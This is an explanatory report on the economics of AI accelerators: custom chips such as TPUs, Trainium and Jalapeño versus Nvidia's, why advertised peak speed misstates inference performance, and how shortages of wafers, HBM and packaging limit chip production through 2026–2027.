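Epoch AI added up the costs of the parts in Nvidia's B200 and estimated a total of about $6,400, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. At a margin of 75–80%, Nvidia would sell the chip for $25,000 to $32,000. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that the price would be between $30,000 and $40,000. The calculations below use $30,000, which lies in both price ranges and implies a margin of 79%.

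Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom, a chip company, does the detailed physical design, orders the chips from TSMC, and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. At 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

| Chip | Production cost | Estimated price to the buyer |
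|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $5,700–7,300 | about $30,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 |
| Google TPU v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 |
| Google TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 |

The TPU v7 and the B200 have nearly the same peak speed, so their prices can be compared directly. A v7 costs Google about $18,000 less than a B200. About $1,400 of the difference comes from the TPU's lower production cost, and the rest comes from margins, since Nvidia keeps about $23,600 on each B200 and Broadcom about $7,000 on each TPU. The gap in production cost would be wider if the TPU did far more per transistor, because it would then need much less silicon for the same speed. Analysts' estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000, but margins account for most of the difference at either end.

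Besides price, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, cited efficiency as a reason for Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can do more computing if its chips use less energy per operation, whatever they cost. OpenAI claimed in June 2026 that its own early tests showed Jalapeño had much better performance per watt than the best current chips. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, Ho also argued that a company can design a chip and its own models together without showing its research to an outside chipmaker.

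### How many chips pay for a design

A company that designs a chip pays for the design once and saves money on every chip it uses. The number of chips it needs to break even is

design cost / saving per chip

Good figures for design cost are scarce. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI's First Custom AI Chip 'Jalapeño' Built With Broadcom*, says a complex processor can cost "hundreds of millions" but gives no source. If the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $18,000, the company breaks even at about 28,000 chips.

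The company also needs software to run its models on the new chip. If 500 engineers work on this for three years at $500,000 a year each, that adds $750 million, and the company then needs about 69,000 chips. Nvidia has similar costs but spreads them over far more sales. Its operating expenses, which include research and software for all its products, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or 8% of revenue.

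These figures assume that the chip arrives on time and matches Nvidia's. If it does only a fraction *f* of the work of a B200, each one replaces only that fraction of a B200, so the saving is

*f* × $30,000 − $12,000

A late chip loses value in much the same way. Computation per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, so $22,700 buys what $30,000 bought a year earlier. Nvidia could also cut its margin. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives the company's margin forecast for the next quarter as 71–72%. At a 71.5% margin, a B200 would sell for about $22,500.

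| Case | Saving per custom chip | Chips to recover $500 million | Chips to recover $1.25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a B200 | $18,000 | 28,000 | 69,000 |
| Equal, but a year late | $10,700 | 47,000 | 117,000 |
| Equal, but Nvidia's margin falls to 71.5% | $10,500 | 48,000 | 119,000 |
| Does 60% of the work | $6,000 | 83,000 | 208,000 |
| Does 40% of the work | none | never | never |

Even in the best case with software included, the buyer needs as much computing power as $2.1 billion of Nvidia chips would provide. It has to meet that threshold again for each new generation. Few organisations buy on that scale, and most of those that do are large cloud companies or leading AI labs.

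Amazon saves money by commissioning its own chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Getting the same speed from Nvidia B200s would cost about $8,000. Amazon had installed or received 1.4 million Trainium2s by February 2026, so it saved roughly $5.6 billion on hardware. The price is low partly because Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, whose costs the $4,000 may not include.

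Other programmes have done less well. In October 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ cited media reports that Microsoft's and Meta's efforts had run into delays or failed to match Nvidia's chips. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, but most of the chips it has deployed are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel needs outside buyers to recover the cost of its Gaudi chips, but it missed a $500 million sales target for 2024 and wrote off $361 million in Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025.

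AI tools may now be making it cheaper to design a chip. Ho says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI took nine months to get from the first detailed design code to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. The usual time is 18 months to two years. OpenAI has a reason to advertise this result because it sells the coding tool its engineers used. Still, a shorter schedule would reduce the design cost and the risk of the chip arriving late. The first version left room for improvement, since a revision reportedly raised performance per watt by up to 25%.

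### The market in late 2026

Nvidia still accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, which totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s, or 5% of the total, and the Chinese company Huawei had about 4%. That leaves about a quarter for Google and AMD. AMD had sold only about $10 billion of AI chips by autumn 2025, so Google's TPUs probably made up around a fifth of the total.

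| Company | Chip | Scale | Share of world compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | about $12 billion spent with Broadcom in 2025 | around 20% |
| Amazon | Trainium | 1.4 million Trainium2 | about 5% |
| Meta | MTIA | "hundreds of thousands", mostly slow early models | very small |
| Microsoft | Maia | little public information | very small |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | first deployment planned for late 2026 | none |

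The shares for Google and Amazon are rough calculations from Epoch's estimates. Epoch doesn't count Meta's or Microsoft's chips, but it thinks all the chips it leaves out add up to less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. Amazon's chips mainly serve Anthropic, and two Amazon data centre sites built for Anthropic held about a million Trainium2 chips by then.

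In October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators and networking systems with Broadcom. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts including servers and cooling, which is typical of current AI chips, that is about 5 million chips, far above any break-even number in the table. The rollout runs until 2029, but OpenAI needs computing power sooner and reportedly also plans to buy TPUs from Google. Bikash Barai, a technology founder quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*, calls designing a chip and having enough computing capacity "two very different problems".

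Google used to offer TPUs only through its own cloud service. In the second quarter of 2026 it began selling them for use in other companies' data centres, and TPUs now run in Meta's. Oracle will rent them out from 2027. In October 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, named TPU system sales as one reason for a 103% rise in its cloud revenue, without giving a figure for those sales. Forecasts for 2027 range from $62.5 billion at TD Cowen to $99 billion at Wells Fargo, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Google* (2026), an article in the Greek business press.

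Anthropic has made the largest known commitment. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, takes the figures from Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic will pay $161.2 billion over five years to lease TPU systems through Broadcom and expects to spend another $125–150 billion on TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031. Parekh adds a $114.5 billion contract with Google Cloud to reach roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's total compute commitments. But Anthropic hasn't said how much of the Google Cloud contract is for TPUs, so the amount clearly for TPUs is closer to $300 billion.

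A company that buys TPUs avoids the cost of designing a chip but gives up part of the saving from having its own. The $12,000 Google pays for a v7 includes Broadcom's margin, and an outside customer may have to pay Google or a cloud provider a further margin. As TPUs go on general sale, they become more like Nvidia's chips, and only Google is sure to avoid that further margin.

### Do custom chips add to the world's compute?

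Nearly all of these chips, whoever designs them, depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers. If those suppliers are already at full capacity, a new custom chip takes the place of another chip, which changes who gets the compute without increasing the world's total.

Custom chips could reduce the world's total compute. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips provide about 0.9 million H100-equivalents of peak speed. The same amount of memory would have supplied 700,000 Nvidia B200s, which each have twice the memory and nearly four times the peak speed of a Trainium2, and together provide 1.75 million H100-equivalents. If memory was the tightest limit on production, as it may have been in late 2025, Amazon's chips reduced the world's peak compute while saving Amazon money. This comparison is simplified, because the B200 was just becoming available when Amazon began installing Trainium2. Peak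 speed is also a poor measure of inference performance, since a chip with more memory per unit of speed can do more useful work than its peak speed suggests.

The argument that custom chips add compute is that more of their price goes toward production. If factories have spare capacity, $12 billion buys a million TPU v7s or 400,000 B200s, so a fixed budget buys two and a half times as many TPUs. Even when factories are full, buying custom chips directs more money to the companies that could expand. About $6,400 of the $30,000 price of a B200 pays for production, compared with about $12,600 of the same amount spent on TPUs. TSMC and the memory makers therefore receive twice as much revenue and have more reason to build. Nvidia can use its larger margin for other purposes, and in the October quarter the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases.

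Buyers with their own chips also press suppliers directly for more capacity. Ho and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have spent the past two years visiting factories to ask for it. It isn't clear how much capacity this adds, since Nvidia does the same on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and attributes the rise mainly to long-term memory contracts. Some of that money may pay for new memory plants, but such contracts can also reserve existing output that other chip designers would have used.

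Nvidia's sales don't show clearly whether custom chips are replacing its own. Its revenue from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rose 71% in the year to October 2026, although several of them now use their own chips. Revenue from its other data-centre customers rose 195%. Slower growth in sales to hyperscalers would be expected if custom chips were replacing Nvidia's, but sales to the other customers started from a much smaller base, and some of those customers rent computing power to the same AI developers.

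For now, custom chips probably affect who gets compute more than how much there is, because memory is scarce. Over several years they should increase the total somewhat, since more of each dollar spent goes to the suppliers that have to expand. Nvidia expects to use $203 billion of its commitments in its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028, so other chip designers may have to compete for memory for at least another year.

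## Does a chip's advertised speed measure the work it can do?

A chip's advertised speed, or peak speed, assumes that every arithmetic circuit has numbers to work on at every tick of the clock. In practice the circuits often wait for data, so the chip completes fewer operations each second than advertised. In its 2023 study of AI hardware, Epoch AI estimated this delivered speed at perhaps 20–70% of peak in AI training and 5–20% in common supercomputing work. It can fall below 1% when a chip generates text for a single user.

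### The roofline model

Engineers estimate delivered speed with the roofline model, which compares two limits:

delivered speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its HBM each second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The limit on a program's speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat.

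SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. That is 591 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations for each byte it loads from memory leaves some of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

Suppose an H100 holds a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, and generates text for one user. For every token it must read all 70 GB of weights and do one multiplication and one addition with each, or 2 operations per byte. Its memory can supply 3.35 TB a second, so the chip can do at most 3.35 × 2 = 6.7 trillion operations a second, which is 0.3% of peak. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.07. The essay *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture* gives a similar figure for text generation, about 1.6 operations per byte.

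In training, the same chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight on all of them. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights by 4,096 lists of 4,096 data values, all in 16-bit numbers, takes about 137 billion operations. The chip moves 101 MB to read the two matrices and write the result, so it does 1,365 operations per byte. At 16 bits, the H100 needs only 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. The arithmetic takes 139 microseconds and the memory traffic takes 30, so peak speed is the limit.

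Training still runs below chips' peak speed, partly because large models are trained on many chips that have to exchange results. Jung (2025) argues in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* that this communication often takes up most of the running time in large systems. Jung's employer, Panmnesia, sells technology for connecting chips.

*The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that the limit on a chip's speed changes during inference. The chip reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so arithmetic speed is the limit at first. It then generates the reply one token at a time, which makes memory bandwidth the limit.

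### Arithmetic speed has outgrown memory

Memory has improved more slowly than speed at a fixed number format, which doubled every 2.3 years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Across the 47 AI chips in Epoch's 2023 study, memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and capacity every 4 years. Over ten years, these rates would multiply speed by about 20 and bandwidth by about 5.4, so a program would have to do nearly four times as many operations per byte transferred to keep the newer chip equally busy.

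These trends leave out matrix units, which widened the gap further by adding arithmetic speed without adding bandwidth. Shorter numbers don't widen it by themselves. When every number takes half the bits, memory delivers twice as many numbers a second, so the arithmetic and memory limits rise together.

SemiAnalysis' specifications bring the comparison up to Blackwell. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second:

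| Chip | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Bandwidth | Link speed | Chips in a linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 8 |
| H200 | 1,979 | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 8 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 8 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 268 GB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 8 |
| GB300 (72-chip rack) | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 GB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 72 |

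Memory bandwidth kept up with 8-bit speed from the H100 to the B200, which has 2.3 times the speed and 2.4 times the bandwidth. At 4 bits, speed has again grown faster than bandwidth, because Nvidia raised 4-bit speed by 50% from the B200 to the B300 and left bandwidth at 8 TB/s.

Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for Rubin, 3.3 times the GB300's speed. Bandwidth rises about 2–3× with each generation of GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, while latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, hasn't improved. AMD's MI455X, which uses the new HBM4 memory, reaches 23.3 TB/s, as PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports. Even if Rubin matched that, its bandwidth would be 2.9 times the GB300's, so 4-bit speed would again have grown slightly faster. Early training results are also below the advertised 3.3×. Nvidia reports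 up to 2× the GB300's performance per chip on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*.

### Batches, links and racks

Operators recover much of the lost speed by serving many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to a token from each conversation, so it does more operations per byte it reads. But each conversation also needs a cache that stores the attention values for all its earlier tokens. The cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read it again for every new token. Memory capacity therefore limits how many conversations the chip can serve at once.

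The table continues the example of the 70-billion-weight model, assuming that each conversation has a 1 GB cache, memory is the only limit, and sending data between chips takes no time.

| Hardware | Conversations per chip | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second per chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, one user | 1 | 47 | 47 | 0.3% |
| One H100, memory full | 10 | 42 | 420 | 3% |
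| One H200, memory full | 71 | 34 | 2,400 | 17% |
| Eight linked H100s | 71 | 42 | 3,000 | 21% |
| Eight linked H200s | 132 | 34 | 4,500 | 32% |

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, but a single H200 produces nearly six times as many tokens as a single H100. This is because the H200 has 71 GB of memory left after storing the model's weights, while the H100 has 10 GB left. Linking eight H100s raises the output of each about sevenfold because they share one copy of the weights, which frees most of their memory for conversations. In linked groups, the H200's advantage shrinks to 1.5×.

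Larger batches make each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two MLPerf results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack systems. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user, and nine in ten requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, 61 times as many, but each user got only 32 tokens a second and the wait for the first token grew to 9.2 seconds. A single delivered speed therefore can't describe this kind of system.

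Rack-sized groups help most with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the experts. If a server with eight chips and a rack with 72 serve the same number of users per chip, the rack has nine times as many users, so each expert receives nine times as many tokens each time a chip reads that expert's weights. The rack has to send each token's data to the chips that hold the right experts and back, which takes very fast links. PCI Express, the ordinary connection inside a server, quadrupled in speed between 2011 and 2023, to 128 GB/s. Nvidia's NVLink gave the H100 seven times that, counting traffic in both directions.

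Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 serving DeepSeek's R1 model produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-chip server. The same silicon produced 4,130 per chip in a 72-chip rack, 4.4 times as many, although the rack version's peak speed is only 11% higher.

Software also uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Operators can process prompts on one set of chips and generate replies on another, so that a long prompt doesn't hold up replies in progress. When batches are small, a model can predict several tokens at once, a method that The Decoder describes among the software changes behind Nvidia's recent MLPerf records.

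Software improvements make it hard to credit a measured speedup to the hardware. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on one model between February and May 2026 after three changes to an open-source program. SemiAnalysis measured gains of up to 55× for Nvidia's GB200 rack over the H100, though peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The 55× figure comes from the most favourable comparison, so typical gains are smaller.

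### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, describes the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many AI agents' requests a chip can serve at once. Li uses the index to estimate the world's capacity for running agents. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each modelled request has a history of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Agents produce this pattern because after every step they send the model their whole history plus a little new text. Operators therefore have to keep very large caches, and SemiAnalysis notes that they must either move these caches between chips or send each request to the machine that already holds its history.

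The index measures capacity in GB300-equivalents, counting one GB300 as eight H200s even though its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times an H200's. In a year, agentic capacity grew 4.6× while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6×, so the average unit of peak 8-bit compute could support about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

Most of that increase came from a change in the mix of chips. By mid-2026 the Blackwell family supplied about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak compute. Blackwell chips had about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of peak speed as the other chips, so the average rose as their share of the stock grew. Google's TPU v7 supplied another 14% of agentic capacity.

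Another benchmark shows an even wider gap between generations. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, counts how many coding agents a system can serve while meeting set response times. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. Nvidia ran the tests and has an interest in showing a large gap, but memory capacity could explain a good part of it. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights takes up at least 800 GB, which would leave about 41 GB per chip for conversations in an eight-chip H200 server and about 267 GB per chip in a GB300 rack.

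The 4.6× figure depends on three assumptions:

- **Long histories.** The histories in Artificial Analysis' test average about 27,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled ordinary use with 8,000 input tokens and agents with 25,000 or 128,000. A history of 262,000 tokens favours chips with a lot of memory, so capacity for short chats probably grew less than 4.6×.
- **Equally good software.** The index leaves out the quality of each chip's software. When Epoch tested it with Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 delivered about half the modelled throughput. If every chip falls short by half, the growth rate is unaffected. If older chips come closer to their modelled speed, because engineers have had longer to tune their software, true growth was slower.
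- **Accurate sales data.** Epoch's 90% range covers errors in the estimates of how many chips of each type companies shipped. It doesn't cover the choice of workload or the software.

Epoch expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is well below the growth of the stock. The gain from the next chip is also smaller. On the index, a Rubin chip equals about 2.2 GB300s, whereas a GB300 equals eight H200s.

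### Where peak speed misleads

Peak speed is a fair guide to how chips perform in training, where they do a lot of arithmetic per byte of data they move, but it can be badly misleading for generating text.

Advertised speed overstates the gain from using fewer bits per number when only some of the data shrinks. In the example with eight linked H100s, storing the weights in 4 bits frees 35 GB out of 640 GB. This lets the group serve 6% more conversations, even though halving the bits would double peak speed on a chip built for 4-bit arithmetic. The group could serve more if the operator also stored the caches in fewer bits. On a single H100, storing only the weights in 4 bits would raise the number of conversations from 10 to 45, because the weights fill most of the memory, but the chip's peak speed wouldn't change. H100-equivalents avoid part of the problem because they ignore advertised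 4-bit speeds.

Peak speed understates the gain from memory and from links between chips. AMD's MI450X and MI455X have the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth, but the MI455X has 432 GB of memory to the MI450X's 288 GB. Both chips count as the same number of H100-equivalents, even though the MI455X can hold more conversations or a larger model. A buyer who pays extra for memory or for a 72-chip rack also appears to get less computation per dollar, because the price includes these parts but peak speed doesn't reflect what they add.

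## How are more AI chips made, and does volume make them cheaper?

Chipmakers also add AI compute by making more chips. Each chip needs a logic die, several stacks of HBM and a packaging step that joins them, and the scarcest of these limits how many chips the industry can deliver. Higher volume has probably made each chip somewhat cheaper to produce, but supply is so short that suppliers have kept at least part of the saving.

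### From wafer to finished chip

A designer such as Nvidia sends TSMC files that describe a chip's layout. TSMC turns them into photomasks, which work like stencils for light, and uses them on silicon wafers 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the policy think tank IAPS, explains the cycle. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, wash away part of the coating and etch the material underneath. They repeat this layer by layer, in hundreds of steps, to form first the transistors and then the metal wiring. Each step treats the whole wafer, so all the dies on it are made together.

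The next factory cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and throws away the faulty ones. TSMC then uses CoWoS to mount the good dies and their HBM stacks on a silicon base, and the finished package goes through tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting a finished logic wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more, so the wafer leaves the factory roughly ten weeks before the chip ships. Other Epoch pages give 12 or 16 weeks, though the 16-week figure probably includes some of the wafer's time on the production line.

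New factories take far longer. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a technology, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years. A buyer who wants more chips this year is mostly competing for output that TSMC and the memory makers planned years ago.

### How much compute one wafer holds

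To work out how many wafers a batch of chips needs, Epoch AI uses this formula:

wafers = chips / (dies per wafer × share of good dies × share of good packages)

Turned around, it shows what one wafer provides. For the H100, whose die measures 814 mm²:

1. Epoch leaves out a 3 mm ring at the wafer's edge, so the usable area is about 67,900 mm². That would hold 83 dies if they fitted perfectly. Rectangles waste space on a circle, and the usual correction leaves about 60.
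2. Between 50% and 85% of dies at advanced nodes work. At 70%, a value picked here for illustration, 42 of the 60 are good.
3. The mature form of CoWoS used for the H100 succeeds 95–99% of the time. At 97%, 41 chips survive.

One 5 nm wafer therefore gives about 41 H100-equivalents. Epoch's range of yields puts the answer anywhere from 29 to 50.

Nvidia's B300 uses two dies of about the same size. The 42 good dies make 21 pairs, and if 94% of them survive the newer and harder form of CoWoS, the wafer yields about 20 chips. Each counts as 2.5 H100s, so the wafer yields the equivalent of about 49 H100s.

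Two estimates of the silicon cost per chip roughly agree. Epoch uses a price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, which at 20 chips per wafer is nearly $900 per chip. A similar chip, the B200, costs about $6,400 to make. Logic accounts for 13–14% of what designers spend on components, which would be $830–900 for the B200.

### Which part was scarce, and when

The limit on AI chip production moved from packaging to memory within about a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used. The table gives their share of world supply.

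| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

A share near 100% doesn't prove a shortage, since the four companies might be the only customers. But TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out through 2025, and SK Hynix and Micron, the two largest HBM suppliers other than Samsung, sold all their output for that year.

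The packaging bottleneck eased because TSMC expanded capacity quickly. Its CoWoS capacity went from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Using the midpoint of each range, capacity grew 4.8× in two years. The estimate for the end of 2026 is 90,000–110,000, which would slow annual growth to 1.4×, from 2.6× in 2024 and 1.9× in 2025.

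The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened for two reasons. First, Chinese companies stockpiled it before the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion. Second, the controls freed supply for American chip designers, but their new chips use so much memory that they bought more than the controls had freed. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB on the H100. (Some specifications list 268 GB, probably because they count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.) Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market nearly doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion.

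Epoch AI's published figures for 2025 seem inconsistent. One analysis found that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and about 12% of advanced logic (wafers at 3 to 5 nm). The May 2026 announcement of the components explorer gives 80–85% for packaging and about 11% for logic, and the explorer's methodology gives 87% and 10%.

The packaging figures differ because they cover different periods. The four designers used 99% of supply in the first quarter of 2025 and 83–86% in the other three, which averages 87% for the year. The 80–85% figure describes the months after the shortage eased. The analysis that found over 90% measures supply about eight weeks earlier, because chips are packaged before they are sold. Its period starts around November 2024, so it includes more months when supply was tight and leaves out the last weeks of 2025, when capacity was largest. Supply was 580,000–625,000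 wafers in that period, compared with about 644,000 in calendar year 2025. The four designers used about 560,000 wafers, which is 90–97% of the first total and 87% of the second.

The logic figures differ for much the same reason, though the number of wafers is nearly the same in both periods. Ten per cent of the calendar year's 3.8 million wafers is about 380,000, and 12% of the earlier window's 3.2–3.5 million is 380,000–420,000.

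### The shortage of 3 nm wafers

Advanced logic limited AI chip production less in 2025 because phones and PCs used most of it, so an AI chip designer could get more by outbidding them. That changed in 2026, when most of the large AI chip families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, moved to 3 nm at about the same time.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a March article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers as well as the AI chips. The article blamed the shortage on late investment. The rush for AI chips began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC had also run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory floor where the machines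 stand, so buying more machines would not be enough.

News since March fits the forecast. In June, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that TSMC had raised 3 nm capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month and still couldn't meet demand. Epoch's estimate for late 2025 works out to about 133,000 a month, so capacity had grown by a fifth to a third in half a year. In October, TSMC told investors that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박's report on the call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026).

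The March article was less accurate on packaging, which it described as tight but easing. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply by mid-September. Epoch expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. AI chip designers therefore probably faced shortages of advanced wafers, packaging and HBM at the same time in late 2026, and more of one would have added few chips without more of the others.

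### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

AI chip production can grow without new factories if other customers get fewer wafers. But a group of buyers with 12% of the world's advanced wafers can multiply its use by at most 100 / 12, or about 8.3.

Epoch's estimates roughly separate the two kinds of growth from 2024 to 2025. The change in the four designers' share of each component measures how much they took from others, and the growth in world supply measures how much factories added.

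| Component | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Growth from a larger share | Growth from larger supply | Most a larger share could still add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 7.1% | 10% | 1.4× | 1.5× | 10× |
| HBM, by value | 66% | 90% | 1.4× | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| CoWoS packaging | at least 82% | 87% | at most 1.1× | 1.8× | 1.15× |

The 2024 packaging share leaves out Amazon, so the true gain from a larger share is smaller than shown. The HBM row reflects both quantity and price, because Epoch measures the market in dollars.

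Logic is the only component of which AI could still take a much larger share, and the table overstates how much larger. Its last column treats all wafers from 3 to 5 nm as interchangeable, but the new chips need 3 nm. If Chiam and colleagues are right, AI's share of 3 nm output will grow by nearly half from 2026 to 2027, reaching 86%. Taking the rest would then increase AI's supply of 3 nm wafers by a factor of only 1.16.

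If TSMC makes about two million 3 nm wafers in 2026, AI's share of just under 60% would be more than a million. In 2025 the four designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers of all kinds. The 2026 count also includes CPUs and networking chips, but AI's use of advanced silicon has clearly more than doubled.

Chiam and colleagues estimated how many AI chips could be made if phone makers gave up some of their wafers. Phones were due to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026, and a quarter of those, about 109,000, would make roughly 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, these chips would provide about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the AI compute sold in the third quarter of 2025. That is 32 H100-equivalents per wafer, fewer than a cheaper 5 nm wafer provides when used for B300s. The same 3 nm wafers would make only 0.7 million Rubins, or about six per wafer,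 which is so few that the estimate probably includes the 3 nm CPUs and networking chips installed alongside them.

Phone makers may give up these wafers without TSMC deciding to take them away. More expensive memory raises phone prices, so fewer people buy phones and phone makers cancel part of their wafer orders. TSMC also has reasons to favour AI customers, whose dies are larger and whose orders are growing faster.

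Memory production is harder to shift from consumer electronics to AI chips. A 25% cut in consumer electronics shipments would free nearly 80% as many bits of memory as 2026's HBM demand. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would meet only about 27% of that demand, or about 20% with the newer HBM4, which needs nearly four times the area. Chiam and colleagues think a 10–15% cut is more likely, which would free about half as much. Memory makers also have less reason to switch than they used to, because ordinary memory is now so expensive that it earns them about as much as HBM or more.

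### Building more capacity

Once AI has taken most of the wafers, output can grow only as fast as suppliers build. In its October 2026 call, TSMC described nearly 20 factories under construction, with 13 planned in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript, gives the dates for 3 nm:

| New 3 nm factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
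| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Once a process reaches its planned capacity, TSMC usually stops adding to it and puts its money into the next one. It is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm. This adds 3 nm capacity sooner but reduces capacity at 5 nm, which Nvidia still uses for its Blackwell chips. For 2 nm, TSMC expects to more than double annual capacity in 2027.

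박 reports that TSMC said its total capacity has historically grown by only mid-to-high single-digit percentages a year. Epoch's wafer estimates show world output at 3 and 5 nm growing 53% in 2025. Both can be true because TSMC builds mostly at the leading edge and its older lines grow slowly. Still, the figures show how demanding a rapid expansion at 3 nm is for a company used to slower growth.

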